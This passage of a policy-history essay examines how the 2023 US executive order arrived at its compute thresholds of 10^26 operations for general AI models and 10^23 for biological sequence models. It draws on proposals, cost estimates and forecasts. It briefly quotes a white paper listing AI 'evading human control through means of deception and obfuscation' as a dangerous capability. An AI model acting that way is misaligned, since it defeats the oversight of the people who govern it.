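On 21 July, the day after the CNAS reply, the White House announced the voluntary commitments. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the seven companies that made them. Under the official text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2,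 Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) kept the phrase "overall more powerful".

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the promises about models covered only the next generation. CNAS (2023) pointed out that they would not cover a new model no more capable than GPT-4. It also noted that the white paper had argued for regulating this same category of models.

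"Overall more powerful" may be good enough for a promise, but it is hard to enforce as a legal duty, because companies could argue about which model was more powerful and would often not know until training was over. Someone who wanted to keep roughly the same scope and make it measurable could have proceeded like this:

1. Replace "powerful" with training compute.
2. Estimate the compute of the largest model on the list. OpenAI had not published a figure for GPT-4, but *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) cites an estimate from 2023 of 2.2 × 10^25 operations.
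3. Add a margin, since the estimate is uncertain and the test was meant to exclude models at GPT-4's level.
4. Round up to the next power of ten, which is 10^26, or about 4.5 times the estimate.

No published document shows officials making this conversion, but other writers have since made the same kind. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) translates "above the frontier" as 10^26 operations, "at the frontier" as 10^25 and "below the frontier" as 10^24.

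The conversion would also have changed which models were covered. A language model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in early 2024 would probably have been more powerful than GPT-4, so the commitments would have covered it, but its developer would not have had to report it under the order. The same could have been true of a model trained with even less compute, if it used a more efficient algorithm. The order would have left out almost all image generators, because a developer could beat DALL-E 2 with far less than 10^26 operations.

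Even so, the commitments explain the general level of the order's threshold better than the white paper does. Buchanan described the order as building on the commitments, and both the order and the commitments left out every model then on sale. But the commitments can't explain why the drafters chose 10^26 rather than, for example, 5 × 10^25.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

On 20 October, ten days before the signing, Egan and Heim (2023) published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a detailed proposal for the kind of duty that the order placed on cloud companies. They wanted providers to verify the identity and ownership of customers who bought very large amounts of compute, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. They thought the Commerce Department should run the scheme under an executive order, perhaps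 by building on President Trump's 2021 order on foreign users of American cloud services.

Egan and Heim defined their threshold in total operations, because providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations without looking at a customer's data. They gave no number, but wrote that the initial threshold could be the amount of compute used to train current models "like GPT-4 or Claude 2", which would have affected only a handful of models at the time. GPT-4's training compute is estimated at 2.2 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the order's figure. Unlike the order, Egan and Heim did not limit their scheme to foreign customers.

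Egan and Heim discussed a problem that the order did not address, which is that a provider can see how many chip-hours a customer has used but not what they were for. Developers run many experiments before and alongside the final training run, so their total use could be two to four times the compute of that run. A customer could also stay below the threshold by splitting a project between several providers, just as some bank customers break up deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule.

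Egan and Heim expected few customers to fall near the threshold, because frontier training uses far more compute than ordinary AI projects. If that is right, the exact threshold matters little at first, and a round number is reasonable. The argument weakens as more companies train models close to the threshold.

The proposals also differed on whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that it might fall as algorithms improve. Fist and colleagues thought the licensing threshold could slowly rise as safety measures improved, so that smaller companies would not need a licence. Egan and Heim thought either could happen and asked for regular reviews. The order similarly left later changes to the Secretary of Commerce.

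Their paper probably came too late to affect the order, since officials were already planning the duty on cloud providers in September. Officials might have seen an unpublished version, but there is no evidence that they did. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Fist's summary of expert workshops, probably also came too late, since *From Principles to Rules* (2024) dates it to 26 October. Toner and Fist reported that compute thresholds could be useful in legal definitions of frontier AI, and that staff from Microsoft and OpenAI had taken part as technical contributors. The workshops took place before the summary was published, so people may have passed on what they heard there.

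The table sets these texts beside Alstott's testimony.

| Date in 2023 | Author | Figure or test | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | OpenAI | No figure; models likely to be more capable than those shown to be safe | Licensing |
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26 operations, as an example | Defining frontier models; exempting smaller ones |
| 7 July | Schuett and colleagues | "A certain threshold" | Reporting of training runs |
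| 20 July | Fist and colleagues | About 10^27 bit operations (6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits) | Identifying the next generation of models |
| 21 July | White House and seven companies | More powerful than GPT-4 and other named models | Scope of the voluntary commitments |
| 19 September | Alstott | More than 10^26 operations | Protecting models from theft and leaks |
| 20 October | Egan and Heim | Compute used for GPT-4 or Claude 2 | Customer checks by cloud providers |

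### Whether the drafters borrowed 10^26

Two texts in the table used 10^26 before the order did. This is weak evidence that the drafters copied the number from either of them, because people who set compute thresholds nearly always use whole powers of ten. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight later proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. All twelve of the limits they express in operations, or operations per second, are whole powers of ten. The only other numerical limit is a number of chips.

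A drafter in 2023 who wanted a power of ten that was above GPT-4's training compute, but that developers might reach within a few years, would have had only 10^26 and perhaps 10^27 to choose from. Two people choosing between those independently and at random would agree half the time, while they would always agree if one copied the other. The match therefore only about doubles the odds of copying over coincidence. If the white paper and the order had both used 7 × 10^25, coincidence would be very hard to believe.

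*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the order's figure arbitrary. That is fair if it means nobody has published a calculation leading to 10^26, but the range of sensible choices was limited. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered both GPT-4 and Falcon-180B, an openly released model that the same paper puts at 3.8 × 10^24 operations.

*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark 2024) compares the order with the European Union's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the order's. The EU's number can't have been a model for the American one, because Egan and Heim noted in October 2023 that the draft act had no requirements based on compute. But it does show that 10^26 wasn't the only possible choice, which makes the match between the white paper and the order less likely to be a coincidence.

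The order's wording is better evidence of a link to the white paper. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". All but disinformation reappear in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, the last in almost the same words. Non-experts, weapons and cyberattacks were common topics in 2023, but the pairing of deception with obfuscation is unusual enough to suggest that a drafter had read the white paper, or something based on it.

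The paper could have been the source of at most one of the order's three numbers. It has no threshold like the order's biological one. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models from their definition, even dangerous ones such as models that optimise how virulent a germ is, and thought more targeted rules might suit them better. The appendix doesn't propose a limit of 10^20 operations per second for clusters either. The order also counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, whereas the paper discusses "FLOP".

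The general threshold more likely than not came from this circle of researchers and company staff, directly or through RAND, rather than from officials working it out from scratch. The figure was in print, people who had used or cited it were writing to the White House, and part of the order's definition closely resembles the paper's. How the figure reached the order is much less certain. Alstott could have taken 10^26 from the white paper and passed it on, officials could have found it themselves, or someone from one of the companies could have mentioned it during the talks on the voluntary commitments. Dated copies of the drafts that RAND staff reportedly gave the White House might settle the question, but none is known to be public.

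## Why the general threshold was set at 10^26

An official in the Biden administration said that the White House chose 10^26 operations so that the AI models of October 2023 would fall below the threshold and the next generation of leading models would probably exceed it. Nobody in the government is known to have given any other reason. This explanation accounts well for the threshold's approximate size, but several other numbers would have served the same purpose.

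### Where the official's explanation comes from

The official spoke at a virtual briefing before the White House released the order. Paul Scharre, the director of studies at CNAS, attended and later described the remark to *TIME*. Henshall (2023) reported it in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* on 1 November, two days after the signing. The published version is therefore a paraphrase of what Scharre remembered. Henshall did not name the official, and the White House did not answer his request for comment before publication.

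Scharre wrote down the explanation the next day in CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), an annotated copy of the order. He attributed it to "administration officials" and wrote that they had aimed to cover future systems but not existing ones. This shows that Henshall understood him correctly, but both accounts come from Scharre. His colleagues at CNAS had also proposed a threshold for next-generation models in July, so he already knew the idea when he heard the official describe it.

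A senior official said something similar about the new reporting duty on a separate White House press call. MeriTalk's *White House Acting Aggressively to Fulfill AI EO* quotes the official as saying, "My understanding is that it will not catch any systems currently on the market," and calling the duty "primarily a forward-looking action for the next generation of models". CIO Dive printed the same remarks.

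These quotations are more direct than Scharre's account but slightly weaker evidence of motive. They describe which models the threshold would affect, while Scharre said officials chose the number to produce that effect. The phrase "my understanding" also suggests that somebody else did the calculation.

The two events may not be independent either. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who attended the same briefing as Scharre, told Henshall that a senior official at the briefing said Biden had asked his team to find every lever and pull them all. The official on the press call used almost the same phrase, so one person may have spoken at both events, or different officials may have worked from the same notes. Several credible people heard the explanation, but it may have only one source inside the White House.

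The official on the press call also said that the threshold would not affect systems trained by "graduate students or even professors", which suggests that the White House wanted to spare small developers too. The official added that the duty applied only "above a threshold of capability". The order counted operations and did not test what a model could do, so this description is literally wrong, but it suggests that officials treated training compute as a measure of capability.

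### Whether existing models were below 10^26

GPT-4 is the obvious model to check, because it was the most capable one available to the public. Henshall cited an estimate from Epoch, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, which put GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of the threshold. Stanford HAI's *Decoding the White House AI Executive Order’s Achievements*, an analysis by scholars at Stanford University, gives the figure as 2.1 × 10^25 operations:

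10^26 ÷ (2.1 × 10^25) ≈ 4.8

OpenAI had not published the true figure. Scharre wrote that the estimate of around 2 × 10^25 rested on leaked information. In *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave about the same number and called it a rumour. The Stanford scholars credited their figure to Anderljung and colleagues. These numbers agree closely, but they may all come from the same leak, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are right.

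Estimates of this kind can be far off. Epoch AI inferred the compute for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, from the model's benchmark scores, and it labels the figure "low-precision" in its list of models above 10^25 operations.

However, the official's statement allows for a large error in the estimate. If the true figure was four times the estimate, GPT-4 was still below the threshold. If the true figure was lower than the estimate, GPT-4 was further below the threshold, and the next generation would have taken longer to reach it.

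The other models of the time were probably smaller. The threshold was about 26 times Falcon-180B's estimated training compute. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani found in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that every open model released by then was well below the threshold. Closed models are harder to check because, as Scharre pointed out, some companies kept the technical details secret. But a secret model above the threshold would have needed nearly five times GPT-4's compute without being noticeably better, so the first half of the official's explanation is almost certainly true.

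### How soon the next generation would reach the threshold

The second half of the explanation was a forecast. Whether it was reasonable depends on how fast training compute was growing, and the two articles that report the official's reasoning give different rates. Henshall, citing Epoch, wrote that the compute used to train AI models had doubled every six months for a decade. Scharre wrote that it was doubling about every ten months, but referred only to large models, which may explain part of the difference.

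Closing a 4.8-fold gap takes about 2.25 doublings, which is 13.5 months at the faster rate and 22.5 months at the slower one. The result also depends on the starting date. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so its successors were already some months into development when Biden signed the order, but no larger model had appeared by then.

| Start of the count | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 10 months |
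|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release, March 2023 | Late April 2024 | Late January 2025 |
| Signing of the order, October 2023 | Mid-December 2024 | Mid-September 2025 |

Anyone making this calculation in October 2023 would have expected the first model above 10^26 within about two years, and possibly within six months. That fits the official's claim that the next generation would probably be covered.

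The earliest date in the table turned out to be too early. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, published in the late summer of 2024, reported that no publicly available model had yet passed 10^26, though some companies had probably started to build one. (ABC News, like CIO Dive before it, mistakenly gave the threshold as a number of operations per second.)

"Next generation" was also a less reliable guide to training compute than the official may have assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number version of GPT, but GPT-5 broke the pattern and used less than GPT-4.5.

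The official's explanation does not by itself account for the choice of 10^26 over 10^27. If officials had expected GPT-4's successor to follow the hundredfold pattern, it would have needed about 2 × 10^27 operations. Any threshold between GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 and that figure would have excluded current models and included the next one, so both 10^26 and 10^27 would have worked. If officials had been more cautious and expected only a tenfold increase, to about 2 × 10^26, then 10^26 would have been the only whole power of ten that worked.

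### What a training run of 10^26 operations cost

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out in 2024 what a developer would have to spend to reach the threshold. Clark assumed that the developer used Nvidia's H100, then the company's latest AI chip, and calculated with 8-bit numbers, a compact format that makes the chip faster. The calculation has five steps:

1. The H100's maximum speed in this format is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet gives almost twice that, but the higher figure depends on a shortcut that developers generally can't use in training.
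2. At 40% utilisation, the chip performs 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Clark compared this with the roughly 46% that Google reported for its PaLM model.
3. One hour has 3,600 seconds, so the chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations per hour.
4. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 34.7 million chip-hours. A developer with 10,000 chips would need around 145 days.
5. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill comes to about $69 million.

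Clark then multiplied the result by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures in large training runs, and arrived at about $104 million. He also did the calculation for the older A100 at 60% utilisation and $0.80 per hour, and got $119 million before that allowance.

The estimated cost depends heavily on the assumptions. In the 16-bit format that most developers used in 2023, an H100 runs at about half the speed, so the same run would cost around $139 million, or $208 million with failures. Heim and Koessler put the cost at $70 million, using a rental price of $1.80 per hour, which they call optimistic. Their figure covers only the final training run, not staff or earlier experiments. On these estimates, 10^26 operations cost roughly $70 million to $200 million at the time.

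Clark published his calculation after the order, so it can't be the source of the number. But it supports the white paper's estimate of nearly $100 million or more, which was published before the order. Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million, the approximate cost of reaching the European Union's threshold of 10^25. He guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them. By Clark's reckoning, a threshold of 10^26 would cover a few large American companies, and lowering it to 10^25 would add start-ups.

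California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million. The cost condition would have kept smaller developers exempt as computing became cheaper. The executive order had no such condition. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $104 million in 2024 would cost about $10 million seven years later.

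### What officials gained by setting the threshold above existing models

The high threshold meant that no company had to report on a product it was already selling. Section 4.2(b) applied to "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and made no exception for models trained before the order. If Biden had used 10^25, OpenAI would probably have had to report on GPT-4's security and its safety tests. The government would have faced an awkward decision if the reports were worrying. A senior official told CIO Dive that the White House had not considered restrictions on systems already public, such as removing them from the market.

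The threshold also limited the number of companies involved, and those companies had mostly agreed to cooperate. Timothy B. Lee listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as the organisations most likely to train a model above it in the next year or two. All four were covered by the voluntary commitments made in July.

The high threshold reduced the legal risk. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force and the Army, told Henshall that using the Defense Production Act to require disclosure was "very aggressive" and that developers might challenge it in court. He thought a challenge was unlikely, though, because almost all the affected companies were already working with the government on AI safety. A threshold of 10^24 or 10^25 could have covered companies that had made no promises and had more reason to sue. No official is known to have mentioned this advantage,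 but government lawyers very likely noticed it.

Finally, the gap gave everyone time to prepare. The order allowed the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidance on red-team tests. If training compute had doubled every six months from the signing, the first model above 10^26 would have arrived about five months after that deadline. Companies also knew well in advance which of their planned models they would have to report.

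These benefits were bound to shrink as computing grew cheaper and more plentiful. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Jaeho Lee (2025) calculated that the biggest data centre could train more than 20 models of GPT-4's scale in a month. Twenty such runs would take about 4 × 10^26 operations, so by December 2025 a single site could pass the order's threshold in around a week. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 by 2030.

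### The missing link to a measured danger

The disadvantage of this method is that it based the threshold on the size of existing models rather than on evidence about what makes a model dangerous. Nobody had shown that a model becomes able to help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack at 10^26 operations, or at any other amount. The Stanford scholars complained that the order explained neither why compute was the default test nor how the White House had set the values. They also asked why heavy investment in computing should attract more scrutiny than proven harm. They pointed to AI systems that discover toxic chemicals or predict protein structures, which could be more dangerous than a chatbot but take far less compute to train.

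Officials had no better test in 2023. Scharre told Henshall that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to need reporting. Toner thought it was "kind of crazy" that companies were building systems that they believed might be dangerous and whose abilities they did not understand, and she saw the order as a demand for more information. On this view, the government did not know where the danger began, and it set a threshold to get reports that would help it find out.

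The threshold is indirectly linked to danger. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047, described the link in a 2024 letter to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. ABC News reported that Wiener argued developers had tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that a threshold of 10^26 was a clear way to exempt models known to lack them. His argument rests only on people having experience with models below the threshold and none with models above it, so it doesn't require evidence that the larger models are dangerous.

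Wiener's argument is sensible, but it was weaker in October 2023, when developers had done less testing. It also conflicts with Alstott's warning to the Senate that existing models could help with biological attacks. If he was right, a threshold above every existing model exempted some of the systems that worried him. Yet Alstott himself had suggested 10^26, perhaps because it was too late to protect models that companies had already released.

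Trump's order of June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified cyber benchmark and to decide when a model should count as a "covered frontier model", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order. The benchmark measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but it covers only cyber risk, and agencies can't use it before a model has been trained.

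### Other explanations for the number

Three other explanations for 10^26 are plausible. Officials may have wanted a round number, they may have wanted one the companies would accept, or they may have thought models of this size would be dangerous. All three are consistent with what the official said at the briefing.

The largest gap in the official's explanation is that a threshold of 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 would also have worked, and the preference for a round number explains why neither was chosen. Because the only compute figures for GPT-4 came from leaks, a more exact threshold would have implied knowledge that officials did not have. 10^26 is the lowest whole power of ten above GPT-4's compute, so future models would reach it before any other.

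The evidence that officials chose the number to please the companies is weaker. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, called the order "a clear case of regulatory capture" in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, a post in his newsletter, Hardcore Software. The leading companies had reason to like the threshold, since it exempted everything they were selling. It also resembled OpenAI's proposal in June to register future, more capable models. But companies that wanted to avoid reporting would have preferred 10^27, which would have given them at least another year and a half at the growth rates of the time. There is no evidence that any company asked for 10^26. Most likely, the companies helped to establish the principle of regulating only the next generation of models, and somebody else chose the number to implement it.

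A judgement about risk must have played some part, since there would be little reason to watch the next generation of models unless they might be dangerous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate committee in July 2023 that extrapolating from existing systems suggested AI could greatly speed up work on biological weapons within two to three years. CNAS quotes this testimony in its notes on the order, where Scharre calls the dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model "somewhat speculative" but adds that the best models already showed early signs of them.

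Amodei's forecast can be converted into compute. If the largest model in July 2023 had used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and training compute then doubled every ten months, the largest models two to three years later would have used between 1.1 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26. If it doubled every six months, the range would be 3.4 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27. In both cases, the order's threshold is just below the level at which Amodei expected trouble, where a government would want an early warning. There is no sign that anyone in the White House did this calculation. The calculation shows only that people who took such forecasts seriously would have found 10^26 reasonable and had good grounds to reject 10^27 as too late.

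The most likely explanation combines these accounts. Officials expected the next generation of models to bring new dangers and wanted reporting to begin when those models arrived. They chose 10^26, the first power of ten above GPT-4's training compute and a threshold that had already been suggested. The companies' willingness to accept this number made it easier to adopt.

### The charge that 10^26 was arbitrary

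Timothy B. Lee wrote the day after the signing that the order "just sets an arbitrary threshold", though he did not mean this as a reason to reject it. He pointed out that a broad definition would burden small organisations with harmless models, while a narrow one would miss dangerous models. He expected the Commerce Department to replace the "crude numerical thresholds" with better standards.

Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, was more hostile. ABC News quoted him asking on a podcast in 2024, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" This misses the point as an objection to Biden's order, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, summarised in *On the Executive Order* as permission to do anything as long as the developer told the government about it. Mowshowitz thought the White House had set the thresholds "reasonably and conservatively".

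Horowitz could answer that reports may lead to restrictions. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Henshall that if a company reported a dangerous model, he expected the government to block its release or even order its deletion. Blanchard thought such action would have a weaker legal basis than the reporting duty. Horowitz also objected to the assumption that only a handful of big companies would ever make the most capable models. Epoch's projection of tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 suggests he had a point about the long term, though it was a better argument for raising the threshold later than for having no threshold.

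Another reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that most legal limits are arbitrary in the same way. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued in comments on a draft California report that most characteristics vary continuously, so there is rarely a "talismanic number" at which things suddenly change. Governments set limits in other fields anyway. Heim and Koessler give the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform does not suddenly become dangerous at that size.

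This reply is enough to defend having a number, but it does not help in choosing between 10^25 and 10^26, which differ tenfold in compute and cost. The comparison with GPT-4 helps with that choice, because a threshold of 10^25 would have covered models already on sale.

### The evidence that compute tracks risk

Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote in a July 2024 paper that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk, and that compute thresholds as governments had set them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker also co-wrote the white paper that offered 10^26 as an example, though not every co-author endorsed everything in it.

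Narayanan and colleagues also doubted that a compute threshold, or any criterion fixed in advance, could predict how risky an individual model would be. They noted that once a developer releases a model openly, others can cheaply fine-tune it to behave very differently without having to report anything. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told ABC News that governments had adopted the measure in "good faith" but that it was already becoming obsolete because developers were making smaller models more capable. He thought the models with the largest effect on society should meet the highest standards, whatever their size.

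The threshold could not reliably separate models by ability, because a model can be improved after its main training run. Heim and Koessler's paper, which defends compute thresholds, cites research in which such improvements raised a model's abilities as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. The order's threshold was a little under five times the compute used to train GPT-4. An improved version of GPT-4 could therefore have been as capable as an unimproved model trained with 10^26 operations, and OpenAI would not have had to report it.

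Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is crude, but argue that Hooker overlooked what a threshold is for. They think a crude measure is acceptable if it triggers only a light, provisional duty, such as a report or a safety test, while heavier restrictions should depend on more precise evidence. American environmental regulators already work this way, carrying out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The order largely meets Heim and Koessler's standard, since it required only reports.

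Heim and Koessler say that stricter duties should go with higher thresholds, other things being equal. The order's duties were light, which is an argument for a threshold lower than 10^26. The European Union did the opposite and attached heavier duties, including risk assessments and the reporting of serious incidents, to the lower threshold of 10^25. Heim and Koessler make a strong case for using a compute threshold, but they do not try to say whether 10^26 or any other level is right. They write that it is very uncertain how risky models of different sizes are, so a low threshold may cover too many models and a high one too few.

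Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws. He told ABC News that the number of operations was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have" for recognising a model that might be widely capable. He accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor argument for governments to do nothing. Narayanan and colleagues had doubts about individual models, but agreed that the reports taken together could give the government a better picture of the risks.

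### The incentive to stay just below the threshold

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, warned Henshall that companies might try to build equally capable models with slightly less compute, especially if they feared the reports would expose trade secrets. Narayanan and colleagues imagined a two-tier industry in which some developers trained models of any size and others stayed just under 10^26 to avoid the paperwork.

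A company's incentive to stay below the threshold depended on how far above it the company had planned to go. A developer that intended to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut its training compute by 5% with almost no loss in performance. One that intended to use 3 × 10^26 would have to cut its compute by two-thirds and would probably end up with a worse model than its competitors.

A more efficient method would avoid that sacrifice, but as Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, developers already had a far stronger reason to look for one because efficiency saves them so much money. By Clark's estimate, halving the compute of a run at the threshold would save about $50 million. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz doubted that writing the reports would cost much compared with the computing, and asked whether anyone could name a difficult part.

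Kaushik's point about trade secrets is harder to dismiss, because a leaked report could harm a company more than the work of writing it. The confidentiality rules in the Defense Production Act gave companies some protection, but a company that did not trust the government to follow them would still have had a reason to keep a model just below 10^26. The order did not require the company to explain that choice.

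## The lower number for models trained on biological data

The order set a second threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". No official or adviser is known to have publicly explained that figure or the factor of a thousand. The drafters may have chosen it the way they seem to have chosen 10^26, by rounding the compute of the largest model they had in mind up to the next power of ten. If so, they overlooked or disregarded a Chinese protein model that had passed 10^23 operations months before Biden signed the order.

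### What a biological sequence model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. They can write DNA or RNA the same way, using four letters. A biological sequence model learns from large collections of these strings, much as a chatbot learns from text. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) lists two of the usual training methods: predicting the next token in a sequence and filling in tokens that the developer has hidden. To do either well, the model has to learn patterns that evolution has left in the strings, such as which amino acids tend to occur together.

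Biologists can then use the model to predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of a mutation or design a protein that does not exist in nature. Many of these models use the transformer architecture, as chatbots do, so the 6ND formula works for them too.

Models trained on biological data need less compute mainly because there is less data to train them on. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a January 2024 study by Maug, O'Gara and Besiroglu, estimated that there were about 7 billion known protein sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids each and one token per amino acid, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. The largest text collection in the *ÜberWeb* list is about 25 times bigger.

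A chatbot's training also covers languages, history, programming and many other subjects, while a protein model uses all of its training on proteins. A model can therefore be strong at biology even if its total training compute is small. The simplest argument for giving biological models their own number is that, under the general threshold alone, the government would have heard nothing about the most capable of them for years.

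### Chatbots and biological design tools

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (June 2023), Sandbrink distinguished two dangers that policymakers had tended to discuss together. One is that chatbots make existing knowledge easier to get. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. One suggested reason is that its lead scientist did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, which a chatbot could have explained.

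Biological design tools, Sandbrink's term for systems trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological agents, would mostly help people who are already skilled. The danger is that they increase the maximum harm an attack could cause. Some biologists think natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and being deadly, and a good enough design tool might let someone create a pathogen that does both. Design tools might also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more appealing to governments. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. Design tools could also produce harmful sequences unlike any known pathogen or toxin, which the companies that screen DNA orders would fail to recognise.

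Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative and noted that the tools of the time could design only proteins with fairly simple functions. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, reached a similar view after interviewing more than 30 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. They thought design tools might produce toxins or pathogens worse than those found in nature, but were very uncertain whether the tools would ever reliably design anything as complex as a pathogen. Data linking sequences to their functions was scarce, and somebody would still have to make and test each design in a laboratory.

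This work gives a reason to treat biological models separately, but not to set the threshold at 10^23. Sandbrink named no amount of compute and mainly emphasized testing models before release and screening DNA orders. A few of the experts Carter and colleagues interviewed suggested controlling access to computing, but many others were pessimistic about the idea, partly because developers can train many design tools with modest resources.

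The NTI report also came too late to be a published source for the order. NTI's *Report Recommends New Governance Approaches and Technical Safeguards to Prevent Misuse* announced it in London on the margins of the UK's AI Safety Summit, apparently on the day Biden signed the order. Its argument could have reached the White House earlier by word of mouth, since the field was small. Sandbrink, for example, acknowledged comments from both Nicole Wheeler, who co-wrote the NTI report, and Markus Anderljung, first author on the white paper that offered 10^26 as an example.

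### Whether existing models were below 10^23

An official told reporters that the reporting duty would not apply to any system then on the market. That was almost certainly right for the general threshold, but whether it was right for the biological one depends on which models count.

The best-known protein language model in October 2023 was Meta's ESM-2, released in 2022, whose largest version had 15 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* says that ESM3, a later model in the family, used roughly 25 times as much compute, and ESM3's developers put its total at just over 10^24 operations. ESM-2 therefore took about 4 × 10^22 operations, or two-fifths of the threshold. Epoch AI's study is consistent with this estimate, since it lists ESM-2 among the models trained with at least 10^22 operations but not among those above the threshold.

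The exception was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese biotechnology company. It had 100 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 operations

That is six times the threshold, and it is also Epoch AI's estimate. The hardware gives a second check. The developers used 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023, about 163 days. At the A100's maximum of 312 trillion operations per second, they could have performed around 3.4 × 10^24 operations, so the estimate implies about 18% utilisation, which is low but believable for a long run with interruptions. Training would have stayed under 10^23 operations only if the chips had averaged less than 3% of their maximum speed.

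xTrimoPGLM had passed the threshold by the summer of 2023, about four months before the order was signed, and an early July version of the developers' paper said that training was still going on.

Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, had also used more than 10^23 operations. Its training data included protein and gene databases but was mostly scientific text, so Epoch AI concluded that the biological threshold probably didn't apply.

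The official's remark is true of products from American companies, but not of every biological model in the world. The official was most likely thinking of chatbots and the 10^26 threshold, and there is no report that anyone on the call asked about protein models.

### Possible reasons for the number

*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an analysis of the order's biological provisions by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the lower threshold for biological models would bring them more oversight, but it doesn't explain why the White House chose 10^23. Neither Alstott's testimony nor the white paper includes a number for biological models. That leaves trying to derive the threshold by arithmetic, and three routes are worth trying.

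One possible explanation is that the drafters started from the largest well-known biological model, ESM-2, as the official described for the general threshold. The next power of ten above ESM-2's training compute is 10^23, and the next above GPT-4's is 10^26. The margins are similar, at 2.5 times for ESM-2 and 4.8 times for GPT-4. On this account, nobody chose to make the biological threshold a thousand times lower. The gap resulted from two separate calculations, because ESM-2 used about 500 times less compute than GPT-4.

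The drafters could also have reached the lower number by scaling down the general threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler, citing other researchers, write that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general models. That ratio gives 10^24, so a drafter would have had to divide by another ten, for caution, to reach the order's figure of 10^23.

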